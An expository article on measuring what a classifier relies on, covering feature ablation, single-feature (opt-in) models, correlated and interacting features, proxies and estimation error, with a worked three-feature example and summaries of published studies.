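# Feature ablation and feature weights: how they show what a classifier relies on, and where they mislead

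## What it means for a classifier to rely on a feature

A classifier is a procedure that sorts items into classes using measurements called features. A spam filter sorts emails into spam and legitimate mail, using features such as how often the word "invoice" occurs. A hospital model sorts patients into those likely and unlikely to return within a month, using features such as age. An item's label is the class it really belongs to. Researchers who study feature importance try to establish which features a classifier's decisions depend on, and how much.

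### From features to a decision

To train a classifier, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the known labels of a set of examples as closely as possible. A good match on these training examples proves little, because a flexible model can memorise them. Practitioners therefore set some labelled examples aside and test the finished model on those. The share it gets right is its held-out accuracy. This figure has to be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of a mailbox is legitimate, a filter that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

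Accuracy measures only how often a classifier is right. Most training algorithms instead use a loss, a penalty for each example that is smaller the better the prediction. The usual loss for classifiers that output probabilities is the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true class. The log loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.51 if it was 60%, and 2.30 if it was 10%. Another option is a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, which averages to the error rate. The choice of loss affects how important a feature appears. If a prediction is already correct, a feature that raises the probability of the true class from 60% to 90% lowers the log loss but doesn't change the error rate.

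The simplest classifiers compute a linear score. They multiply each feature by a number, its weight, add up the products, and choose one class if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other class if it does not:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Logistic regression gives each feature a weight. Much of the trouble with feature importance starts when people read these weights as a list of how much each feature matters. Some current models have no such weights. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) studies networks that take labelled rows of a table as context and predict the remaining rows without fitting any parameters to the task. An analyst has to judge feature importance in such a model from its predictions.

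### What the model uses, what the data hold, what causes the label

"Which features matter?" can mean at least three things, which Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) illustrate in *Feature Importance* with a person's age. Algorithmic importance is how much age affected the estimate that a particular model produced. Population-level importance is how important age is in the process that generated the data. Causal importance is how the outcome would have changed if the person had been five years younger.

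Suppose a school wants to predict which pupils will make the basketball team, and its file holds each pupil's height in centimetres, height in inches, and shoe size. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) uses the example of the doubled height column to make the point that a model may learn from only one of the two. If training puts all the weight on centimetres and none on inches, the model doesn't use the inches column, although it predicts the team exactly as well as the centimetres column. Shoe size also predicts the team, since taller pupils tend to have bigger feet, but the coach doesn't pick players for their shoe size. If the school now deletes both height columns and retrains, the new model will rely heavily on shoe size, even though the coach's reasons for picking players haven't changed.

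In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years for 25,535 participants in a US health survey. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, and they deliberately left out body mass index. They then scored all five features with two versions of the Shapley value, a method of dividing credit among features. The version that follows the model's formula gave body mass index no credit, while the version that follows correlations in the data gave it some, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

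Which score is better depends on who is using it. A loan applicant needs an explanation of the bank's model, so Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from a peer-to-peer lender. They then let each applicant reset up to ten features to the average, starting with the highest-scoring. The formula-based ranking cut the predicted odds of default far more than the correlation-based one. A cancer biologist wants to know which genes matter and has no particular interest in the model. For a second test, the team took expression data for 1,000 genes and built an artificial drug response from 40 of them, so that the right answer was known. The correlation-based ranking recovered more of the 40. Part of that advantage came from the model they had chosen, a lasso, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they switched to a penalty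 that spreads weight across the group, the formula-based scores also reflected the correlations better.

A feature of great predictive value can look unimportant merely because one algorithm makes little use of it. To avoid this, *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines importance by the best possible predictor instead of a fitted one. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (Zhao and Williamson, 2026) compares a feature's importance to a fitted procedure with its importance in the population, measuring both by performance with and without the feature. For squared-error loss, the gap between the two is exactly the excess error of the model without the feature minus the excess error of the model with it, where "excess" means above the lowest error achievable with the same set of features.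 The fitted procedure therefore overstates the feature's importance when the model without it has the larger excess error, and understates it when the model with it does. The gap disappears if both models approach their optimum fast enough as the data grow.

A classifier's reliance on a feature does not show that the feature causes the label. Standard supervised models use associations and are not built to represent causal relationships, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes, and more data of the same kind will not change that. *xplainfi* (2026), a software paper, also warns that a feature can be important for prediction without having any effect on the label.

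It is also a mistake to conclude that a feature is not a cause because it adds nothing to the prediction. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the case of a cause that works entirely through an intermediate. A thermostat setting warms a room through the radiator, so anyone who already knows the radiator's temperature learns nothing more about the room from the setting. Association can stand in for causation when someone assigns the feature's values at random, as in a clinical trial, though few classifiers have training data like that. Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under random assignment, the feature is unrelated to the label exactly when changing it has no effect on the label.

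Verdinelli and Wasserman quote other statisticians as saying that "there is no ground truth for variable importance". That seems right if "importance" is left undefined. But once someone specifies which of the three questions they mean and which loss they care about, there is a definite quantity to estimate.

### The predictive value of a set of features

For the question of what the data hold, the standard quantity is the predictive value of a set of features, written v(S). Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define it as a fall in loss:

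v(S) = (average loss of the best constant guess) − (average loss of the best model that uses only the features in S)

The predictive value v(S) of a set of features S is how much the best model using only those features reduces the loss compared with the best constant guess, which gives the same answer for every item. Suppose half of all emails are spam and the loss is the error rate. The best constant guess is wrong 50% of the time. If the best model using only word counts is wrong 20% of the time, word counts have a predictive value of 0.30. The empty set has a value of zero, and adding a feature can never lower v, because the best model can leave the new feature unused. Under log loss, v(S) equals the mutual information between the features and the label, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Under squared error, v(S) is the amount of variance in the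 label that the features explain.

The "best model" is the best of all possible functions, so v is a property of the data. Analysts can only approximate v with models they have trained. Covert and colleagues define a separate quantity for a single fitted model, which they calculate by averaging that model's predictions over the features outside S. It measures how much predictive power the model draws from S, and it can differ from v whenever the model is not the best possible one.

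Many practical questions can be answered with differences between values of v. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who has measurements of several biomarkers and a disease outcome. To learn whether one marker is related to the disease, the doctor needs v of that marker alone. Whether the lab could stop measuring it depends on v of the whole panel minus v of the panel without it, which an ablation study estimates by retraining. To learn whether a few cheaper markers could replace it, the doctor compares v of the cheaper group with and without the marker.

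If every feature contributed a fixed amount, those differences would all be equal and there would be little to argue about. Covert and colleagues point out that this happens only in very simple cases, because a feature's contribution generally depends on which other features are present.

### Correlation and interaction

People often explain this by calling the features "interdependent", which can mean two different things. Features can be correlated, so that knowing one helps to predict the other. This doesn't involve the label. Features can also interact, which means that the effect of one on the label depends on the value of another. Two features can be correlated without interacting, or the reverse.

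Ewald and colleagues give minimal examples of correlation and interaction between features. For correlation, let the label be a copy of feature 1, and let feature 2 be feature 1 plus a little noise. Feature 2 predicts the label well when used alone but adds nothing once feature 1 is available. For interaction, toss two independent fair coins and let the label indicate whether they differ. Either coin alone has a predictive value of zero. Together they determine the label, so the error rate drops from 50% to zero and the pair has a value of 0.5.

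*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) uses house prices to show that a feature's usefulness can depend on which other features are available. Longitude and latitude are of limited use separately but highly predictive in combination, because together they fix the location. Distance to the ocean is useful alone, but the two coordinates can replace it.

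One might hope to tell correlation from interaction by looking at v: subtract the two separate values from the joint value, and read a negative result as redundancy and a positive one as interaction. König and colleagues show that this fails. They take a numerical label

Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂

where both features follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. With c = 0 and independent features, each explains half the variance of Y alone and the two together explain all of it. Now set c to √6, about 2.45, and let the features correlate at 0.5. Each again explains exactly half alone, and together they explain everything. The overlap from the correlation and the gain from the interaction cancel. Every set of features has the same share of variance explained in both cases, so no method that works only from those shares can tell the two apart.

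A proxy is a feature that predicts the label only through its correlation with another feature. Its value can be easy to overlook when that other feature matters only through an interaction. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give an example in which the label is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise, and a proxy Q correlates with Z. None of the three features predicts the label alone, but Q and W together do. If the correlation between Q and Z is 0.9, Q and W explain 81% of what Z and W explain together. Q adds nothing when Z is also included.

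### A three-feature example

A small artificial classifier makes it possible to compare the methods on a case where every quantity is known exactly. There are two equally common classes, A and B, and three features. Within each class the features follow a normal distribution with variance 1. The average of each feature is higher in class B, by 1 for features 1 and 2 and by 0.8 for feature 3. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, like two laboratory readings of nearly the same thing. Feature 3 is independent of both within each class. (Over the pooled data it correlates with them slightly, at about 0.17, because all three run higher in class B.)

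For this situation the best classifier has been textbook material for decades, and Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*, state the formulas. It is a linear score with a threshold, and no other classifier, linear or not, makes fewer errors. The weights are

w = Σ⁻¹d

where d is the list of mean differences (1, 1, 0.8) and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of the features' variances and covariances within a class. Multiplying by the inverse Σ⁻¹ amounts to finding the weights that give back the mean differences when multiplied by Σ. For feature 1 the check is 0.526 × 1 + 0.526 × 0.9 = 1, and feature 2 is identical. Feature 3 has no correlations to account for, so its weight is simply its mean difference.

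| Feature | Mean in class A | Mean in class B | Correlations within a class | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 with feature 2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 with feature 1 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | none | 0.80 |

The threshold lies halfway between the two classes' average scores, at 0.85. An item with feature values 1.2, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 0.63 + 0.21 + 0.40 = 1.24, so the classifier puts it in class B. The score minus the threshold is the logarithm of the odds in favour of B, so it also measures confidence. Here it is about 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 60%. The features' contributions add up on this log-odds scale, so the example contains correlation but no interaction.

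Accuracy follows from how far apart the two classes' scores lie. Call that distance D, in standard deviations of the score. Its square is the sum of the mean differences times their weights:

D² = 1 × 0.526 + 1 × 0.526 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.69

This gives D = 1.30. The threshold is half that distance, 0.65 standard deviations, from each class's average. Accuracy is therefore Φ(D/2) = Φ(0.65) = 74.2%, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below the point z standard deviations above its mean. A constant guess is right half the time, so with the error rate as the loss, the three features together have a predictive value of 0.242.

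## Ablation studies: retraining without a feature

In surgery, ablation means removing tissue. Physiologists also use it to study animals' brains, by removing a part and observing which abilities disappear. The computer scientist Allen Newell applied the term to artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, published in 1975. Speech systems of the time had many components, and the design alone didn't show how much each one contributed. Researchers could find out by removing a component and measuring how well the rest performed, provided that the system could still run without it.

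Most classifiers can't run with an input feature missing. A linear score with twenty weights, for example, is undefined for an item with nineteen measurements. In a feature ablation study, the analyst therefore trains a new model on the remaining features. The new model can shift weight from the missing feature to others that resemble it, so performance falls only to the extent that the other features can't make up for the loss. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* notes that the result describes the learning algorithm and its response to a missing column, more than any single trained model. To audit one particular model, an analyst would do better to shuffle the feature's values without retraining.

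### The procedure

An ablation study has six steps:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a training set and a test set. Fix this division, the loss and the training settings for the whole study.
2. Train the full model on all features and measure its loss on the test set.
3. Delete one feature, or a group of features, from both sets.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what is left and measure its loss on the same test examples.
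5. Subtract the full model's loss from the new model's loss. Put the feature back and move on to the next one.
6. Repeat the study with several random seeds, the starting numbers for the random choices that many algorithms make during training.

With twenty features and five seeds, this takes 105 training runs. In terms of predictive value, the study estimates

ablation drop of feature j = v(all features) − v(all features except j)

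The best constant guess appears in both terms and cancels, so the drop is the loss without the feature minus the loss with it. Statisticians call this quantity LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", a name Lei and colleagues introduced in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). The definition works for any loss. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines it for both squared error and classification loss, and estimates it by fitting the two models on one sample and comparing them on another.

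### The drop in a linear model

For a linear model with squared-error loss, the drop has a simple formula. Suppose the label is a number that follows

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + noise

where the noise averages zero whatever the features are. The best prediction from all the features is the weighted sum, and its mean squared error is the variance of the noise. Now delete Xⱼ. The best prediction from the other features keeps their terms and replaces Xⱼ with the best guess of Xⱼ that they allow, written X̂ⱼ. The new prediction differs from the old one by βⱼ(Xⱼ − X̂ⱼ). The noise is unrelated to this difference, so the mean squared error rises by exactly the average of its square:

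ablation drop of feature j = βⱼ² × average of (Xⱼ − X̂ⱼ)²

The second factor is the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. Suppose a feature has variance 1 and a weight of 2. If it is independent of the other features, the drop is 4. If it and one other feature are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, the other feature predicts 81% of its variance, and the drop is only 4 × 0.19 = 0.76. An independent feature with the same variance and half the weight would rank higher, with a drop of 1. If the data contain an exact copy of the feature, the drop is zero however large the weight.

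Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that zero is the correct answer in the last case, since deleting the feature causes no drop. But they worry that readers will conclude that the label doesn't depend on the feature. They propose dividing the drop by the second factor, which in a linear model leaves βⱼ², the squared weight. In nonlinear models, this rescaling often reduces the effect of correlation but doesn't remove it. It can't help with an exact copy, because the result would be zero divided by zero. They also consider a more thorough correction, estimating what the drop would have been if the feature had been independent of all the others. These estimates have more bias, and they become unreliable when the data contain few examples of the feature combinations they require. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend the simple rescaling.

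However, the rescaled number no longer measures lost performance. A hospital deciding whether to stop paying for a blood test needs the original drop in performance, which includes the effect of correlation. The case for rescaling also assumes that the squared weight is the right measure of importance in a linear model, which Verdinelli and Wasserman themselves call debatable.

### Redundant features and group ablation

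The three-feature example shows that redundancy can hide much of a classifier's reliance on a feature. Deleting a feature changes D, the distance between the two classes' scores, and we calculate accuracy from D as before.

| Features removed | D² | Accuracy of the retrained classifier | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.69 | 74.2% | |
| 1 | 1.64 | 73.9% | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 1.05 | 69.6% | 4.6 points |
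| 1 and 2 | 0.64 | 65.5% | 8.7 points |

Removing either feature 1 or feature 2 raises the other's weight from 0.53 to 1.00, and the retrained classifier is almost as good as the original. The formula for linear models also applies to this classifier if D² replaces the squared error. Removing feature 1 lowers D² by 0.526² × 0.19 = 0.05, and removing feature 3 lowers it by 0.8² × 1 = 0.64.

Someone who looked only at the drops from removing one feature at a time would rank feature 3 far above features 1 and 2, and might delete both of the others as nearly worthless. Deleting both would cause a drop of 8.7 points, almost twice the drop from losing feature 3. Molnar produced the same effect with real data. In a model of bike rentals, temperature was among the most important features. After Molnar added a second column with identical temperatures and retrained, removing either column caused almost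 no drop. Molnar advises anyone using ablation to shorten a list of features to delete one, run the whole study again, and only then choose the next.

Group ablation deals with redundancy by deleting all the features that carry the same information at once, so that none can stand in for another. In *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016), Rinaldo, Wasserman and G'Sell note that their definitions extend to several features without further conceptual difficulty. The results depend on how the features are grouped, however. Suppose the analyst had put feature 1 in a group with feature 3 and left feature 2 by itself. Removing the group would lower the score by 5.1 points and removing feature 2 would lower it by 0.3, so the information that features 1 and 2 share would hardly appear in the results. Trying every possible group is impractical, since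 twenty features form more than a million groups, so methods that average over many sets of features use a sample of them.

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026) ran a large group ablation in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*. They trained a linear classifier on 284 features to distinguish English texts written by people from those written by 30 language models. They sorted the features into eleven areas, such as grammar, emotion and readability, and measured performance by macro F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the two classes. The full classifier scored 83.2%. Removing the three features for lexical richness, which measure how varied a text's vocabulary is, lowered the score by 14.3 points. Removing any other area lowered it by at most 1.5 points, and for eight areas the drop was 0.3 points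 or less.

El Attar and colleagues then removed areas one after another, retraining each time, until only the three lexical-richness features remained. The score was still 78.0%. Removing the other ten areas together therefore lowered the score by 5.2 points, whereas the drops from removing each one alone add up to only 3.5. So the areas overlap to some extent, and the table of single drops leaves out part of their joint contribution.

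The same classifier was also tested on kinds of text and language models that were absent from its training data. It scored 81.1% with all the features, 89.9% after four areas were removed, and 89.4% with lexical richness alone. The rule that adding a feature never lowers predictive value applies to the best possible model for the population the test examples come from. El Attar and colleagues' classifier had learned patterns from its training texts that didn't hold for the new ones, and deleting the features responsible removed those patterns. The 89.9% is probably slightly too high, because the order of removal was based on the drops on the same test texts. The result for lexical richness alone is less open to this objection. An ablation drop measures a feature's effect on a particular test population, and a feature that is useful in one population can be harmful in another.

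### Why drops do not add up to a total

The drops in an ablation table need not add up to the classifier's total improvement over guessing. In the three-feature example, the three single drops sum to 5.3 points, while the full classifier is 24.2 points better than guessing. The sum is smaller because the features overlap and because accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to D². When features interact, the sum can instead be too large. In the two-coin example, removing either coin lowers accuracy by 50 points, so the two drops sum to twice the improvement the pair provides.

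Kirichenko (2026) draws the distinction in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, which compares Russian texts that the same language model wrote for the same assignment under differently worded instructions. The study measures how the wording shifts several machine-likeness scores, including an index whose weights Kirichenko fixed before collecting data. Between two of the wordings, the index fell by 1.77 points. Because the weights are fixed, this change divides exactly into a rise of 1.67 from style features and a fall of 3.44 from formatting.

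Another score is the output of a trained classifier. With all its features, the classifier's estimated probability of machine authorship fell by 9.4 percentage points between the two wordings. Kirichenko then trained a second classifier without the formatting features, and its estimate rose by 1.7 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Kirichenko rejects attributing the 11.1-point difference to formatting, because the second classifier also learned different weights for the style features, so the difference combines the effects of removing formatting and changing those weights. The result does show that the direction of the shift depends on which features the classifier has. Differences in accuracy between separately trained models have the same limitation. They measure the effect of deleting a feature and retraining, but not the feature's share of the original model's performance.

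### Errors in the estimate

Many ablation drops are small, and the errors in measuring them can be just as large. A server that runs a language model for one request at a time can shorten the average wait by answering quick requests first, if it can predict which ones will be quick. In *Clairvoyant*, Sundaresan (2026) trained a classifier to make this prediction from 19 simple features of the prompt, with separate versions trained on three collections of conversations. Sundaresan measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the classifier rated the request with the long answer as more likely to be long than the request with the short one. Removing prompt length lowered ranking accuracy by 2.5 to 3.6 points on all three collections. Removing the features that record the leading verb, such as "explain" or "list", lowered it by 5.0 points on the LMSYS collection and raised it by 3.2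 points on OASST1.

Sundaresan concludes that how useful the verb is depends on the kind of conversation. That may be true, but the rise on OASST1 is weak evidence for it. According to the paper's table of data splits, the OASST1 test set contained 28 requests with short answers and 28 with long ones, so each request appears in 28 of the 784 pairs, or 3.6%. A single request moving from one end of the ranking to the other could account for the entire rise. The LMSYS test set had 200 of each kind, so one request could shift the result by at most half a point, which makes the fall of 5.0 points harder to dismiss. Another hint of noise is that ranking accuracy didn't improve when Sundaresan deleted together the features whose removal had seemed to help on average.

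In the three-feature example, the full classifier and the one without feature 1 disagree on about 4.6% of items. With 1,000 test items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.7 points, roughly twice the true drop of 0.3. An analyst would need roughly 17,000 items for a drop that small to be two standard errors above zero. This calculation assumes that both classifiers are perfectly trained. Real training adds variation, and Sundaresan's ablation used one fixed seed, so its results don't show how large that variation was.

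Training settings are another source of error. Analysts usually choose the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights, by trying several values on the full set of features. If they reuse that value after deleting a feature, the smaller model may perform worse for reasons unrelated to the feature. Choosing the settings again for every deletion avoids this but takes much more computation. Molnar sees a place for both approaches, since reusing the settings keeps the new models closer to the original, while retuning them reveals more about how the features relate to the label. Kirichenko fixed a fault in the procedure that chose the regularisation strength, leaving the texts and features unchanged. On one held-out genre, the fix raised the share of human texts that the classifier mistook for machine text by 23 percentage points, a larger change than many published ablation drops.

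Ordinary confidence intervals fail when a feature adds nothing, which is the case where analysts most need them. To test whether a feature has any importance, an analyst might take the difference in loss between the models with and without it on each test example, average the differences, and apply a t-test. Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026) explain in *Semi-knockoffs* that if the feature adds nothing, the two models approach the same predictions as the data grow. The differences then shrink towards zero along with their variance, and the normal approximation behind the t-test breaks down. Williamson and colleagues refit on an independent part of the data so that the comparison keeps some variance, but this substantially reduces the test's power, so it misses more features that matter. Verdinelli and Wasserman instead widen the interval by a small amount that shrinks as the sample grows.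 Rinaldo and colleagues also define a version of the drop in performance that uses the median over test examples instead of the mean, and inference for the median remains valid under weaker assumptions.

These methods deal with chance variation, but imperfect training also biases the estimate when the models trained with and without the feature fall short of their best possible performance by different amounts. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* that this bias is usually the main problem for flexible models such as neural networks. It shrinks more slowly with the amount of data than the error from a finite test set, so collecting more test examples doesn't remove it.

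Their remedy is to train several models, average their predictions, and measure the drop of the averaged model. The more obvious course is to measure a drop for each model and average the drops. That evens out chance variation but leaves the bias in place, since every one of the drops comes from an imperfect model. Averaging predictions produces a better model to start with. For squared error, Paillard and colleagues show that it multiplies the bias by

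ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

where B is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between their outputs. Ten models that correlate at 0.5 would cut the bias to 55% of its former size. Models that all make the same mistakes would gain nothing.

Paillard and colleagues simulated three artificial datasets with 20 features and 512 examples, and measuring the drop on the averaged model gave more accurate estimates on all three. They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. The average of ten models explained 62% of the variance, against 54% for a typical single model. Drops measured on the averaged model were clearly above zero for IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat. When the drops were measured on each model separately and then averaged, they were hard to tell from zero for both proteins. The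 theory covers classifiers if the loss is convex, as log loss is. It gives no such guarantee for drops in accuracy, because the error rate isn't convex.

### Proxies and indirect influence

Even a perfectly estimated drop can mislead when the purpose of deleting a feature is to stop its influence. Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, use the example of redlining, in which lenders leave race out of a loan decision but include the applicant's zip code. In a segregated city, the zip code is a proxy for race. A model retrained without race can recover much of the information from the zip code, so the ablation drop is small and race still affects who gets a loan. Deleting race and zip code together would reveal the dependence, but it would also discard information in the zip code that is relevant to the loan for other reasons. There may also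 be other proxies that nobody thought to delete.

Adler and colleagues instead delete the feature and then alter the remaining ones so that it can't be inferred from them. Suppose the deleted feature is a person's group and one of the others is income. The method finds each person's income percentile within their own group, say the 30th, and replaces their income with the median of the 30th-percentile incomes across all groups. All groups then have the same distribution of incomes, so you can't tell someone's group from income alone, but people within a group keep their order. The auditor alters every other remaining feature in a similar way, then runs the model on the altered data without retraining it. The fall in accuracy is the deleted feature's indirect influence.

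To test their method on a case with a known answer, Adler and colleagues generated 6,000 items in two classes with five features. Feature A was the row number, which determined the class, B was twice A, and C was minus A. The other two were a random number and a constant. A decision tree trained on these data used only A. An earlier method, based on random permutation, correctly showed that A influenced the tree and that B and C did not. Under Adler and colleagues' method, removing A reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%, and removing B or C reduced it to 53%. An ablation study would have shown no drop for any of the three, since a retrained tree could split on one of the other two.

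The method gave a similar result on US census records used to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The file lists education twice, once in words and once as a number. Removing either column along with its traces lowered a decision tree's accuracy to the same 65%.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't guarantee to remove all of a feature's influence, because it treats the other features one at a time. Two features that carry no information about race separately might still do so in combination. The method can also remove too much. In the three-feature example, features 1 and 3 correlate slightly over the pooled data, but only because both tend to be higher in class B. Removing every trace of feature 1 would also alter feature 3, so the measured influence of feature 1 would include some of the accuracy that feature 3 had supplied on its own.

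## Opt-in models: training on one feature at a time

An analyst can also run an ablation study in reverse, starting with no features and adding a single feature or group of features. A classifier trained this way is an opt-in model. Because it has no other features to use instead, its performance shows the value of the feature or group under study, even when other features in the full set carry the same information.

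The analyst trains a model on feature j alone and compares its test loss with that of the best constant guess. The reduction in loss, called the opt-in score, estimates v({j}), the predictive value of the set containing only feature j.

Papers use several names for this quantity. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call it marginal importance, using "marginal" in the statistical sense of "ignoring the other variables". Ewald and colleagues call it LOCI, for "leave one covariate in", to match LOCO. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 explanation methods, lists it under "univariate predictors". Other papers report results for a single feature or a feature alone. The method takes little compute, since twenty features need only twenty small models and a constant guess.

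### The reversed ranking

In the three-feature example, a classifier trained on one feature separates the classes by that feature's mean difference. Its accuracy is therefore Φ(0.5) = 69.1% for feature 1 or 2, and Φ(0.4) = 65.5% for feature 3.

| Feature | Accuracy alone | Gain over guessing | Ablation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 69.1% | 19.1 points | 0.3 points |
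| 3 | 65.5% | 15.5 points | 4.6 points |

Features 1 and 2 rank above feature 3 in the opt-in models and below it under ablation. Both rankings are correct, because feature 1 or 2 is a better choice than feature 3 when only one can be measured, but feature 3 is the worst one to drop when all three are available.

The three gains add up to about 54 points, more than twice the full classifier's 24.2. Overlap and the use of accuracy as the measure cause this excess, and they also make the ablation drops add up to too little. Feature 3 adds 0.64 to D² when used alone, and removing it lowers D² by the same amount. Feature 1 adds 1.00 when used alone, but removing it lowers D² by only 0.05, so its overlap with feature 2 shows up in both D² and accuracy.

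Analysts rarely start from nothing in practice. A hospital already knows each patient's age and wants to know what a blood test would add. For such cases Ewald and colleagues define a variant that adds the feature to a base set G:

gain of feature j over G = v(G and j) − v(G)

Adding a feature to an empty base gives its opt-in score, and adding it to a base of all the other features gives its ablation drop. In the example, if the base is feature 1, adding feature 2 raises accuracy by 0.5 points and adding feature 3 raises it by 4.8 points. If the base is feature 3, adding feature 1 raises accuracy by 8.4 points.

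### Competing words

Turney and Mohammad (2019), in *The natural selection of words*, published both opt-in and ablation results for the same classifier. They tried to predict which word in a set of synonyms, such as "ecstatic", "rapt" and "rapturous", would be the most frequent fifty years later. The synonyms came from WordNet, a lexical database, and the frequencies from the Google Books corpus. They kept only sets in which every word has a single meaning. In the first test, they used data up to 1900 to predict the most frequent word in each of 3,484 sets in 1950. In the second, they used data up to 1950 to predict the most frequent word in each of 4,092 sets in 2000. For each test, they trained the classifier on a period fifty years earlier.

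They used naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. For most features, it fits one normal distribution to the winning words and another to the losing words. It then combines the evidence from all features into a probability that each word will win, and predicts the word with the highest probability in each set.

The leader changed in only 19.0% of the sets in the first test and 13.3% in the second, so a classifier that always predicts no change would be right more than 80% of the time. Turney and Mohammad therefore used an F-score for changes of leader, which balances misses against false alarms and is zero for a classifier that always predicts no change. Random guessing, their baseline, scored 24.8% and 17.3% on the two tests, while the full classifier scored 38.5% and 43.3%.

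The table shows changes in F-score, in points. It compares each feature alone with random guessing, and each removal with the full classifier. Asterisks mark the results that *The natural selection of words* reports as statistically significant at the 95% level.

| Feature | Test 1, alone | Test 1, removed | Test 2, alone | Test 2, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length relative to the longest synonym | +6.36* | 0.00 | +6.85* | −0.61 |
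| Number of syllables | +0.86 | +0.12 | +3.48* | +0.03 |
| Three-letter sequences found in no synonym | +1.66* | −3.49* | +3.71* | +0.71 |
| Share of three-letter sequences found in synonyms | −2.72* | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Number of related forms, such as "hunger" and "hungry" | −0.02 | −0.07 | +1.22 | −0.58 |
| Relative growth | +3.95* | −1.43 | +10.10* | −0.76 |
| Linear extrapolation | +9.62* | −2.54* | +23.49* | −10.08* |
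| Age of the word | +5.01* | −0.19 | +5.52* | −0.29 |

On the second test, relative growth gains 10.10 points alone, but removing it loses only 0.76, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Linear extrapolation gains 23.49 points alone, and removing it loses 10.08. Turney and Mohammad conclude that most of the features are useful, that combining them hides this, and that the features must therefore be highly correlated.

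The definitions of these two features support that conclusion. Relative growth is the change in a word's share of its set's uses over the past fifty years. Linear extrapolation adds that change to the word's present share. "Ecstatic" rose from 23% of its set's uses around 1850 to 34% around 1900, so its relative growth is 0.11 and its linear extrapolation is 0.45. Removing relative growth does little harm to a classifier that still has linear extrapolation, but removing linear extrapolation does far more, because no other feature measures how common the word is at present.

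The inference is less secure for the other features. A feature can raise accuracy much more when used alone than its removal lowers it, without being redundant, as feature 3 in the three-feature example does. Naive Bayes also complicates the inference because it counts overlapping evidence twice. In the three-feature example, it would give features 1 and 2 full weight each and reach 73.4% accuracy. Deleting feature 1 would stop the double counting and raise accuracy to 73.9%. A small loss on removal may therefore combine the harm from losing some information with the benefit of less double counting. The correlations between the features would be more direct evidence of redundancy than the two sets of scores.

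The three-letter sequences show the opposite pattern on the first test, where they raise the score by 1.66 points alone and removing them lowers it by 3.49. Naive Bayes can't learn interactions, so the larger drop doesn't show that the sequences interact with another feature. The drop also didn't recur on the second test, where removing them raised the score slightly.

### Credit for another feature's signal

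A weakness of opt-in models, which ablation doesn't share, is that a proxy gets credit for the signal of the feature it stands in for. In the basketball example, shoe size alone would predict the team fairly well, and the score wouldn't show that height was responsible. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 examples in which the formula for the label used only features 4 and 5, and feature 4 was a noisy copy of feature 3. The single-feature scores credited feature 3 as well.

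That credit is an error only if the analyst wants to know which features the label depends on directly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend marginal importance for screening a long list of variables, for judging a cheap measurement by itself, and for finding substitutes when the full set of features is unavailable. In the last case, the analyst wants a good proxy.

Researchers who build tests for language models use opt-in models on groups of inputs, such as the answer choices of a multiple-choice test without the questions. A model that can pick the right answer from the choices alone may not need the skill the test is meant to measure. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose answers without seeing the questions. It reached 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where guessing gives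 50%, and 39% on the exam questions of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten choices per question, it reached 41%, where guessing gives 10%.

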